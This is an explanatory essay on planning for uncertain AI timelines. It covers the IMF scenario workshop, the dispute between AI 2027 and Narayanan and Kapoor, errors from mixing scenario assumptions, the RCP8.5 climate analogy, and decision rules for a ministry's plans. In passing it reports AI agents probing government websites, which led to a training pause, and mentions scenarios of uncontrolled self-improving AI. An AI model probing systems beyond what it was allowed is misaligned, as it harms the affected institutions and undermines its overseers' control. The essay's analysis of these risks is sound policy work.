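In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran an exercise with the opposite design. Its organisers, who included Korinek, fixed what AI could do and varied how fast the world adopted it. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

Around 50 people took part, and an appendix gives the breakdown as about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts. The outside experts came from universities, research institutes, the Federal Reserve and Google DeepMind, among others. The organisers divided everyone into six groups of seven or eight, each with two facilitators, and gave each group one scenario and particular topics, such as trade or financial stability. In the first session, the groups discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing. In the second, they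 discussed how governments would or should respond.

Both scenarios take their assumptions about capability from the heads of leading AI companies. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s it can do most cognitive and physical work, partly through robots. The organisers knew this was much faster than most economic forecasts assume, but chose it to prepare for events outside normal experience.

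In "baseline diffusion", many countries restrict AI and protect jobs, the public remains suspicious, and infrastructure is scarce. In "runaway diffusion", governments hardly interfere, AI agents help to spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some companies operate with no employees at all. The participants' conclusions, before any new policy, differed in several ways:

| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
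|---|---|---|
| Growth | Rises, but more slowly in tightly regulated industries | Rises faster and more widely |
| Jobs | Licences, unions and political protection help older workers keep their jobs, while younger workers face more displacement | Broad losses come early, in services and manufacturing |
| Migration | Displaced workers may seek countries that have not yet automated their work | Rich countries need fewer migrants and have stronger political reasons to keep them out |
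| Public finances | Pressure builds gradually | Revenue from taxes on wages erodes faster while social spending rises |

Other conclusions were the same in both. Productivity rises considerably, but rich countries and the owners of capital gain most, and a few companies dominate the supply of AI. The participants could not tell whether prices would rise or fall, since automation lets the economy produce more while displaced workers spend less. They also warned that financial trouble could come before most of the benefits if investors borrow heavily against profits that take longer than expected to appear.

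The exercise is good evidence that agreeing on a date for powerful AI does not settle how to prepare for it. Two groups of officials could both accept that AI will match human experts by the early 2030s and still need different plans for taxes, migration and banking. However, the exercise's conclusions are the participants' judgments, and most are not based on a model or measurement.

The organisers assumed rapid progress, so the exercise cannot help to decide whether it will happen, or show what a government should expect if AI stalls near its present level and then spreads quickly. Even the conclusions that hold at either speed of adoption may depend on the assumption about capability that both scenarios share. A finance ministry that doubts the AI companies' predictions would have to check those conclusions again in a scenario with weaker AI.

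Holding capability fixed also assumes that slow adoption does not slow the technology down. In the baseline scenario, returns on AI disappoint investors in 2027, and companies that borrowed and issued shares to build data centres get into difficulty. AI still reaches expert level on schedule. That could happen if the richest companies or governments kept paying, but Barhoumi and colleagues do not explain how it does. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object, because they think developers need experience from real use to make AI reliable.

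A planner could combine Korinek's three assumptions about AGI with the IMF's two speeds of adoption to make six scenarios. Both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic could find one that matches their expectations.

### A conversation about 2029 and 2050

Ruth and Oskar are two invented officials at the labour ministry. Ruth expects AGI in 2029, and Oskar expects it in 2050. They first make sure that they define AGI the same way and that both dates refer to its first appearance in a laboratory.

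Ruth explains her date for AGI. "By the end of 2028 AI will be doing nearly all AI research, including choosing the questions as well as running the experiments. After that, I'd give AGI about a year." To her surprise, Oskar accepts the second part. "If that happened, I'd probably expect AGI within a year too. I just don't think it will happen." He expects AI agents to keep doing the engineering while people decide what is worth trying. New ideas would then arrive about as fast as people have them, so he expects AGI around the middle of the century.

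Ruth asks why Oskar is so sure that agents won't learn to choose research directions. He cites Kirgis and colleagues' test, in which the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. Ruth objects that the test covered only two projects, and points to the rising share of Anthropic's research that its own model leads. Oskar replies that Anthropic had its own models do the rating. She concedes this and asks what would change his mind. He says he would move his date many years earlier if independent researchers gave agents fifty open questions and accepted most of the answers. Ruth says she would move hers later if people at the AI companies were still choosing most research directions at the end of 2028.

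They still disagree about the date, but they have traced the 21-year gap between their dates to one question, and they know what evidence each would accept. The ministry could pay for Oskar's test.

Some invented probabilities show how much of the disagreement this question explains. Let *p* be the probability that AI automates AI research by the end of 2028. Ruth and Oskar both think there would then be a 75 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and otherwise a 5 per cent chance. So

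P(AGI by the end of 2029) = 0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Ruth puts *p*, the probability that AI automates research by the end of 2028, at 65 per cent, which gives AGI a 50.5 per cent chance by the end of 2029. Oskar puts *p* at 10 per cent, which gives AGI a 12 per cent chance. They disagree about 2029 only because they disagree about *p*. Both will revise their estimate for AGI to 75 per cent if AI does automate research by the end of 2028, and to 5 per cent if it does not.

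### Disagreeing on facts and disagreeing on causal models

Scenarios work best for disagreements like Ruth and Oskar's. They share a *causal model*, an understanding of what leads to what, but disagree on the factual question of whether AI will be able to do a certain kind of work by a certain date.

Their colleague Ines thinks automating research would change little, because AI systems improve mainly through use in the real world. She agrees with Ruth that AI has a 65 per cent chance of automating research by the end of 2028, but thinks that even with automation, AGI would have only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Without automation, she puts the chance at 5 per cent, as the others do. Her overall estimate is therefore about 8 per cent, even lower than Oskar's.

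If AI automates research, Ruth's estimate will rise from 50.5 to 75 per cent and Ines's from about 8 to 10. The gap between them will grow from about 42 percentage points to 65, although both will have seen the same event and both thought it likely. Oskar's test would not bring their estimates closer. They would have to argue about why research should or should not depend on real-world use.

The dispute between the *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor is largely of this second kind. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This loop is central to the group's case, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue and barely discussed it in their original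 essay. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

Even an ordinary term like "human ability" can mean different things in the two models. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. Korinek's scenarios might have the same problem. He asks whether the brain's abilities have a limit, a question Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject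 because they do not think biology sets the limit on what people can do.

They also doubt the value of forecasting with detailed scenarios. When members of the *AI 2027* group ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, even when the group presses them, because they think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. In their view, forecasting by detailed scenario makes sense only to people who already hold the other worldview. This makes it hard to compare the two sides scenario by scenario, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the side with the more detailed story has the better argument.

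Evidence from the next few years may not show which of the two views is right. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which members of both camps wrote together, describes a two-day workshop in July 2025 at which some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both camps thought that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Neither result would therefore give either camp much reason to change its mind.

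Despite their different causal models, both camps agree in the Asterisk piece that the world would not be normal if "strong AGI" came into use within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work by itself at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own view would then have failed or lost its usefulness. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This gives a test of their view that they accept, but the result might come only when the *AI 2027* group thinks it is too late to prepare.

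People also find it harder to agree on causes as the number of parameters grows. Kilian and colleagues' 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and two people could disagree about how the parameters in any pair affect each other. With three or four parameters, they can discuss every pair.

A planner can find out which kind of disagreement people have by asking each of them to suppose that the disputed event has happened, for example, "Imagine that AI did all AI research next year. What would you expect the year after?" Ruth and Oskar would give similar answers, so the ministry should look for evidence about whether the event is coming. Ruth and Ines would give different answers, so the ministry needs at least one scenario built on each of their models. If every scenario used Ruth's model, the set would vary the date of a takeoff that Ines does not expect at all.

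## What goes wrong when assumptions from different scenarios are mixed

Ruth and Ines need separate scenarios because they disagree about what makes AI improve. Once the labour ministry has both, its officials may be tempted to build one plan from whichever parts of each they find most believable or convenient. They can go wrong in four ways:

- They write a plan that needs facts that cannot hold together.
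- They average dates that people reached by different reasoning.
- They join figures that hold under different conditions.
- They take the benefits from one scenario and the costs from another.

### Facts that cannot hold together

Suppose the ministry expects many office workers to lose their jobs and drafts a programme to retrain them. AI tutors will run the courses, so the programme needs hardly any human staff. The courses will prepare people to become teachers, because officials think AI cannot do that job. The plan therefore assumes both that AI can replace teachers and that it cannot. Officials might miss this contradiction if one team wrote the budget and another chose the courses.

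Barhoumi and colleagues report a milder version of this problem from the International Monetary Fund's workshop on AI, where participants warned that retraining becomes less reliable when the occupations people are training for are shrinking too.

The ministry's plan might still work if the law required a human teacher in every school classroom but not in adult education, because AI tutors could then train people for protected jobs. Officials would have to include that law in the scenario and ask how long voters would keep paying for it.

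An unusual combination of assumptions can still be consistent. *Rich World, Poor World*, an opinion article in Breakthrough Journal, objects that low-emission climate scenarios often combine slow economic growth with fast technological change. Slow growth may well leave less money for new technology, but governments could spend a larger share of their budgets on it. A scenario that uses this combination should include an argument for it.

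### Averaging dates

Suppose half of the ministry's advisers expect AGI in 2028 and the other half expect it in 2050. The average is 2039, so the ministry plans to have its new programmes ready that year. If the first group is right, the programmes come 11 years late. If the second group is right, the ministry has to maintain the programmes for 11 years before anyone needs them, and rewrite them during that time. None of the advisers expects AGI in 2039, and nobody has explained what would cause it to arrive then.

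Averaging often improves a forecast, and taking the median did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the ministry would do better to average its advisers' probabilities than their dates. If each group were certain of its date, the average would be a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, still 50 per cent in 2039, and 100 per cent by the end of 2050. The officials could then see that they have to prepare for two cases, 22 years apart.

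Averaging dates does less harm when people share a causal model and differ only slightly in their estimates. In late 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. The dates appear in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. A plan for 2033 would be within three years of each median.

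Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that humans do better than the best AI, but they do not give a date that a planner could add to this average. If the planner invented one, such as 2075, the average would depend mostly on that invented date.

### Figures with different conditions

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner can't use them unchanged in a scenario where AI companies pause training.

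Some companies did pause training in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it could add safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

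The size of the correction depends on whether the pause stops progress temporarily or causes a lasting slowdown. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the Automated Coder was about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028, assuming that the extra speed AI gives to software engineers doubles every five months. If progress stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, the date would move to the autumn of 2028. If a lasting slowdown raised the doubling time to ten months, the wait would double to about 42 months, moving the date to early 2030.

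A real pause might have a smaller effect than either of these. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a large training run is on hold. If only one company pauses, a rival may reach the milestone on the original date. Anyone who writes a pause into a scenario therefore has to specify who stops, what they stop doing and for how long, and then re-estimate the date.

### Benefits from one scenario and costs from another

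A finance ministry can make a similar mistake with its budget. All the figures in this example are invented.

The government now collects 100 units of revenue, 60 from labour, mainly through wage taxes, and 40 from capital, mainly through profit taxes. The ministry prepares two scenarios. With gradual adoption of AI, most people keep their jobs, and wages and profits both rise a little. With rapid adoption, machines replace many workers, so profits rise steeply while wages fall and more people need support.

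| | Revenue from labour | Revenue from capital | Total revenue | Spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 63 | 44 | 107 | 102 | +5 |
| Rapid adoption | 36 | 72 | 108 | 130 | −22 |
| Mixture | 63 | 72 | 135 | 102 | +33 |

The mixture in the last row takes revenue from capital from the rapid scenario and everything else from the gradual one. Neither scenario produces its surplus of 33. Revenue from capital is higher in the rapid scenario because companies have replaced workers with machines, which also reduces wages and increases the number of people who need support.

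This can happen even when everyone forecasts honestly. The officials who forecast company taxes may have read about soaring AI profits, while those who forecast wages and welfare may have looked at the last few years of employment data. Each group could defend its own figures, and the mistake would appear only when someone added them up. If the government then cut taxes by 33, it would have a deficit of 28 with gradual adoption and 55 with rapid adoption.

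Total revenue is almost the same in the two scenarios, but they differ in where the money comes from and how much the government has to spend. Officials who compared only the revenue totals might wrongly conclude that the speed of adoption hardly matters to the budget. Barhoumi and colleagues discuss shifting taxation towards capital as revenue from wages shrinks.

Mixing can also make the future look too bleak. If the ministry took labour revenue and spending from the rapid scenario and capital revenue from the gradual one, it would project revenue of 36 + 44 = 80 and spending of 130. That deficit of 50 is as artificial as the surplus of 33. A similar deficit could follow a financial crash that destroyed profits after companies had already replaced their workers, but the ministry would need to write that scenario and estimate its figures separately.

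High wages and high profits might also occur together for a time. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research in which wages first rise as AI makes workers more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. The ministry could write a scenario about the early part of this process, but it would need a different figure from 72, which assumes that AI has already replaced many workers. Even in the rapid scenario, the government might collect less than that if capital moves more freely to countries with favourable taxes, as workshop participants expected.

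### The climate pathway that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have faced the same difficulties for years with a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5. It describes a future in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. Global carbon dioxide emissions triple by then, and coal use rises about fivefold.

Researchers normally start with assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, work out the resulting emissions, and calculate how much heat the gases would trap. Climate modellers then use the result. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) explains why RCP8.5 reached modellers differently. Around 2005 the IPCC needed new scenarios, but preparing them would take years. To let modellers carry on in the meantime, it selected four heat pathways, including RCP8.5, from the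 hundreds of scenarios already available. While the modellers worked, other researchers were to work backwards from the same pathways to social and economic conditions that could produce each one.

This saved time but separated the pathways from the assumptions behind them. The database that supplied the pathways carried a warning that differences between them could not "directly be interpreted as a result of climate policy". Many researchers interpreted them that way anyway. In *Have We Already Solved Climate Change?*, Pielke describes studies that treat RCP8.5 as the world's present course and a lower pathway, RCP4.5, as the result of successful policy, and count the whole difference in outcomes as the benefit of cutting emissions.

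The difference could have other causes. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that some scenarios without any climate policy had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5. A government would make the same mistake about AI if it compared the ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies with a scenario of slow progress under strict regulation, and attributed the whole difference to regulation.

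Another problem was that many people called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Even among scenarios without climate policy, the pathway was at about the 90th percentile when researchers published it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

Pielke and Ritchie were harsher, blaming the IPCC for using the label and calling the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. They counted almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 from the start of 2020 to mid-June 2021. The IPCC had chosen RCP8.5 partly to keep new results comparable with old ones and partly because a large change in the climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation. These are good reasons to use the pathway in experiments, but they don't show that it is likely.

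Several scientists replied in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Chris Field and Marcia McNutt agreed that "business as usual" was imprecise, but defended comparisons with a world without climate policy. They also thought warnings about such a world had helped bring about the policies and technologies that made it unlikely. A researcher at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies rejected the label but continued to use RCP8.5 to study what happens as the planet passes particular temperatures, since it matters little for that purpose whether emissions will really rise so far.

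Other scientists at the institute objected to counting papers, because a count cannot show whether a paper's results depend on the pathway being realistic. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), did not object to dropping the term but did not think the change was very substantive. These replies are convincing for research into how the climate works, but less so for budgets and flood defences, where planners need to know how likely a future is.

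Some researchers also defended RCP8.5 as realistic. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that the pathway's total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total, and that it best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Other researchers answered that some of the newer middle scenarios fitted better. Even a good match up to 2050 would not justify using the pathway's figures for 2100, when its large increase in coal use would matter most.

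In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published a new set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, which they now considered implausible. Their medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues compare it with the average of the older scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5°C, and estimate that the world has made around 0.7°C of progress. They acknowledge that nobody can know exactly where the world would otherwise have gone. Measuring progress from RCP8.5 instead would more than double the estimate, to 1.7°C, because it treats an extreme case as the expected one.

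### A middle ground between two accounts of AI

People who read both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* often look for a position halfway between them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because they attribute the effects of technology to different causes. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong.

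For example, an official might accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 but feel reassured because society adapts slowly, which would leave decades to write rules. The assumption of slow adaptation comes from an account in which AI becomes powerful mainly through use in the world. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous system is still inside the company that built it, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives nobody more time to deal with it.

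Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that their own view may be the moderate one people are looking for. They expect AI to change work more than many economists who study the subject do. Some critics of *AI 2027* expect much less.

Their warning is about a risk, though, and doesn't exclude every position in between. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, justifies the middle course in its "Big AI" scenario on the grounds that AI agents speed up engineering but cannot find promising ideas. The *AI 2027* group describes another intermediate position in a footnote to *Common Ground*. If AI took a long time to get from matching the best humans in most jobs to matching them in nearly all, it might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI.

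In *Common Ground*, each side kept its own account of what causes what, and they looked for claims that followed from both accounts rather than for a middle ground. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before then, automating part of the research process will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because some other part will hold the rest back. People whose tasks disappear will probably be able to move to others, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems.

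The two sides differ over whether strong AGI would come from automated research or only after long use in the real world. A planner can therefore use one set of assumptions for the years before strong AGI but needs two branches after that. Averaging the branches would produce a rate of progress that neither side's account explains.

The two sides can also support the same policy for different reasons. Both want governments to watch for rapid, secret improvements in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems improving themselves would lead to superintelligence, but both sides can agree that secrecy would make rapid improvement more dangerous.

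### Treating separate assumptions as one package

Planners can also make the opposite mistake of linking assumptions that do not depend on each other. Most often, they assume that early AI capability must bring rapid adoption. An official who expects expert-level AI by 2030 then plans for mass unemployment in 2031. Another official, who expects adoption to take decades, concludes that powerful AI must be decades away too.

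A scenario can consistently combine early capability with slow adoption, and the IMF workshop used that combination as its baseline. The combination is harder to defend for strong AGI, which could presumably solve many of the problems that delay adoption. A planner who assumes both early strong AGI and slow adoption has to name obstacles that the AGI's abilities would not remove, such as laws that require human judges or a shortage of electricity.

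A forecast can also be right about AI's capabilities but wrong about their effects, or vice versa. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an essay predicting what AI would look like in 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he was remarkably accurate about the technology, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he has acknowledged.

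Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy and about safety can also be separated. They argue that better AI will not by itself remove the barriers to adoption, and that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They say a reader can accept either argument without the other. A labour minister could therefore plan for slow changes in employment while a colleague responsible for security prepares for AI systems that are hard to control.

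The retirement of RCP8.5 could lead people to make the same mistake about climate, by ruling out the severe damage in studies that used it along with its high emissions. Warming also depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. Hausfather and colleagues calculate about a 2 per cent chance of 4°C or more by 2100 even in the new medium scenario. The IPCC has also raised its estimates of the risks at any given level of warming.

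Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each AI policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while changes to workforce programmes can respond to what happens in the labour market. An official who assumed that capability and adoption advance together might delay security measures because employment had not changed, or expand retraining because a new model had done well in tests.

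### A test for any pair of assumptions

The authors of scenarios often check pairs of values before they write anything. Officials can apply a similar check to a finished plan by taking any two of its assumptions and going through four steps:

1. Write down each assumption with its date, its source and the conditions attached to it.
2. Ask what would make the first one true, and whether that would also change the second. Then do the same in reverse.
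3. Describe a way in which both could be true in the same country at the same time.
4. If either assumption includes a figure, estimate it again for the combined case.

If nobody can complete the third step, the officials should drop one of the assumptions or plan for each separately. If someone can, the officials have a new scenario and should check its other assumptions too.

| Pair of assumptions | Could both be true? | What the planner should do |
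|---|---|---|
| AI tutors replace teachers; teaching jobs are safe from AI | Only if something such as a law protects the jobs | Add the law to the scenario or change the plan |
| The Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028; all AI companies stop improving their models for a year | Not if the 2028 date assumed no pause | Estimate a new date |
| Revenue from labour is 63; revenue from capital is 72 | Not with the causes given for these figures | Use the figures from one scenario, or write another |
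| AI reaches expert level by 2030; adoption takes decades | Yes, if rules, costs and habits hold adoption back | Keep both |
| Emissions follow the medium climate scenario; warming exceeds 4°C by 2100 | Yes, if the climate responds unusually strongly | Keep both, and note that this is unlikely |

The test still depends on judgement, because the ministry's officials may miss a mechanism that exists, and a clever adviser can invent one for almost anything. It helps to have someone who disagrees with the plan do the third step, since the plan's author has an interest in finding that its parts fit together.

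### Mixed plans and portfolios

Planners can prepare for several scenarios without mixing their assumptions. A *mixed plan* works only if assumptions from different scenarios all come true. A *portfolio* is a set of measures for different scenarios, chosen in the knowledge that some will be unnecessary.

The tax cut of 33 in the invented budget was a mixed plan because it depended on the wages of one scenario and the profits of the other. Suppose the government instead spends 2 units on a system that could quickly identify and pay people who lose their jobs. The system prevents enough waste to cut other spending from 130 to 120 if adoption is rapid, but saves nothing if adoption is gradual.

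| | Balance without the system | Balance with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 107 − 102 = +5 | 107 − 104 = +3 |
| Rapid adoption | 108 − 130 = −22 | 108 − 122 = −14 |

The government could combine this with ordinary retraining courses, which would be more useful if adoption were gradual. It would have to be able to afford both measures whichever scenario occurs, so the ministry has to charge the full cost of the portfolio to each scenario. Counting the 2 units only in the rapid scenario would mix assumptions again, because the government has to pay for the system before it knows which scenario is coming.

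The measures in a portfolio also have to be compatible with each other, even when they prepare for incompatible scenarios. If the payment system and the retraining courses needed the same few hundred specialists in the same year, the ministry could run only one properly. Some policies conflict more directly. A government that expects the scenario in *AI 2027* might want to restrict powerful models to a few closely guarded companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor want many people to have access so that they can build defences. A government cannot take both precautions with the same model.

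## Choosing plans that hold up across timelines

A government that cannot take every precaution has to choose between plans before it knows which scenario will occur. A *robust plan* does acceptably well in every scenario the planner considers, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. A *contingent plan* helps only if a particular scenario occurs. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend robust plans for economic policy. They reason that policymakers cannot assume a single baseline future because the spread of AI depends on the decisions of managers, workers and governments.

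Their advice can be followed only if a robust plan exists, and that depends on what each plan would achieve in each scenario.

### Three plans for the labour ministry

Suppose the labour ministry considers three scenarios much like Korinek's: AGI arrives in 5 years, AGI arrives in 20 years, or business continues as usual and displaced workers find other jobs. Its officials have drafted three plans:

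- **Crash programme:** the ministry immediately rebuilds unemployment insurance and retraining to cope with mass job losses.
- **Wait:** it changes nothing until the effects of AI are clear.
- **Build capacity and watch signposts:** it hires specialists, drafts laws and sets up a payment system that it can expand quickly. It also chooses *signposts*, observable developments that would show which scenario is coming about, and expands the system if it sees them.

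The officials score each plan from 0 to 100 by how well the country would fare after paying for it. The scores are invented.

| Plan | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Wait | 5 | 60 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 50 | 65 | 65 |

The crash programme scores badly under business as usual because the ministry spends heavily to prepare for job losses that never come. Waiting scores badly if AGI arrives in 5 years because the ministry starts work only after people have lost their jobs. If the officials consider any score of 40 or more acceptable, building capacity is their only robust plan.

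### Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

One plan *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Officials can discard a dominated plan whatever they believe about timing. For example, if an adviser proposed a half-sized crash programme that scored 45, 55 and 40, the ministry could reject it because building capacity does better in all three scenarios. None of the three original plans dominates another, because each is the best in one scenario.

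Officials who use *maximin* choose the plan whose worst score across the scenarios is highest. Those who use *minimax regret* first work out each plan's regret in each scenario, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for that scenario. They then choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Worst score | Regret: AGI in 5 years | Regret: AGI in 20 years | Regret: business as usual | Largest regret |
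|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 20 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 5 | 65 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| Build capacity | **50** | 20 | 0 | 15 | **20** |

Both rules favour building capacity. Neither requires planners to estimate how likely the scenarios are, though critics doubt that planners can avoid that judgement.

### How much disagreement a plan can tolerate

Officials who are willing to use probabilities can calculate each plan's expected payoff by multiplying its scores by the probabilities of the scenarios and adding the results. Suppose that only the two extreme scenarios are possible, and let *p* be the probability of AGI in 5 years. The expected payoffs are then

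- crash programme: 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*
- wait: 5*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 75*p*
- build capacity: 50*p* + 65(1 − *p*) = 65 − 15*p*.

Building capacity beats waiting if *p* is above 25 per cent, and beats the crash programme if *p* is below about 69 per cent. An official who puts *p* at 30 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 65 per cent should therefore choose the same plan, and they don't need to settle their dispute about timing first.

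Outside that range, the dispute affects the choice of plan. Oskar, the official who expects AGI around 2050, gave it only a 12 per cent chance by the end of 2029. If he gave the 5-year scenario the same probability and business as usual the remaining 88 per cent, he would prefer to wait, with an expected payoff of 71 against 63 for building capacity. But most of his remaining probability belongs closer to the 20-year scenario. If he gave that scenario 60 per cent and business as usual 28 per cent, the expected payoff from waiting would fall to 59 while building capacity would still give 63, so he would agree with his colleagues.

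### When preparation comes too late

The score of 50 for building capacity depends on the ministry having its system working within 5 years. If the legislation and hiring take 6 years instead, the score for AGI in 5 years falls from 50 to 15, and the other scores stay the same.

None of the three plans is now robust, because each scores below 40 in at least one scenario. The two rules also select different plans. Maximin selects the crash programme, whose worst score of 20 is the highest of the three. Minimax regret still selects building capacity, but only narrowly, because its largest regret is 55, compared with 60 for the crash programme.

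If only the two extreme scenarios are considered, building capacity no longer has the highest expected payoff at any value of *p*. The crash programme is better if *p* is above 48 per cent, and waiting is better if it is below. At 48 per cent, both give 44 and building capacity gives 41. The officials who put *p* at 30 and 65 per cent now want opposite plans. Building capacity could still have the highest expected payoff if they thought the 20-year scenario likely. If they gave it 50 per cent and each of the others 25, building capacity would give 52.5, waiting about 51 and the crash programme 47.5.

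Neither rule is a safe guide here. Maximin compares only the worst scores, 20 and 15, so it leaves out both the crash programme's lead of 55 points over building capacity if AGI arrives in 5 years and its shortfall of 45 points under business as usual. More strangely, under minimax regret, adding a plan that nobody should choose can change the choice between two others. Suppose someone proposes an emergency decree that would score 100 if AGI arrived in 5 years and zero otherwise. The ministry would reject the decree, since its largest regret is 80. But the decree's score of 100 raises the regret of building capacity in the 5-year scenario to 85, so the rule now favours the crash programme.

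Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making* that starts from a proposed plan. Analysts run the plan through many computer-generated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. The ministry can do a small version by hand, varying only the score of building capacity if AGI arrives in 5 years:

| Score falls below | Consequence for building capacity |
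|---|---|
| 40 | It no longer meets the officials' standard for a robust plan |
| About 21 | No probability gives it the highest expected payoff between the two extreme scenarios |
| 20 | Maximin favours the crash programme |
| 10 | Minimax regret favours the crash programme |

The officials might therefore gain more by finding out how long the system would take to build, and shortening that time, than by trying to improve their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

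### Which policies depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on assumptions about timing. They expect some investments to be worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes through a completely different technical approach. Their examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. Skilled government testers can evaluate whatever kind of system companies build.

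Other policies make sense only on one view of timing. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that dangerous AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce assumes that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and decide how they will revisit them. Their advice to match each policy to the most relevant evidence also rests on assumptions about timing, which differ by area:

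| Area | What should prompt action | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A demonstrated capability that changes what attackers can do in practice | The shortest plausible timeline |
| Research, infrastructure and training of specialists | Nothing; support should be continuous | None |
| Jobs and education | Changes in employment, wages or productivity | Disruption takes years, and the government has prepared its response in advance |

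The advice on jobs depends more on timing than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI could suddenly replace a wide range of office work, and that comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough for retraining to help. Responding to observed job losses therefore works only if the losses come gradually.

Their advice on research is also less neutral than it seems. They write for American policymakers who want to keep a lead in AI, and research programmes lose value if governments keep starting and stopping them. But someone who fears a fast takeoff would object that public support for AI research could make one happen sooner. That person would rate continuous support poorly in the 5-year scenario, and so would not consider it robust.

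### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for expertise and testing that they can still use.

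The opposing argument is that the harm from preparing too much, such as badly written rules discouraging research, is easier to overlook than a disaster. Such rules could also hinder people who use AI to defend against attacks.

Both arguments are about payoffs, so the ministry's table can make them more exact. Let *G* be what the ministry gains by preparing instead of waiting if AGI comes in 5 years, and *L* what it loses by preparing if business continues as usual. If these are the only possibilities, preparing is better when

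*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the original scores, building capacity gains 45 points in the first case and loses 15 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in 5 years is above 25 per cent. The crash programme gains 65 and loses 60, so the chance would have to be above 48 per cent. The threshold is lower for building capacity because it gains three times as much as it loses, while the crash programme gains only slightly more than it loses. Showing that the government should hire more testers is therefore not enough to show that it should impose emergency rules.

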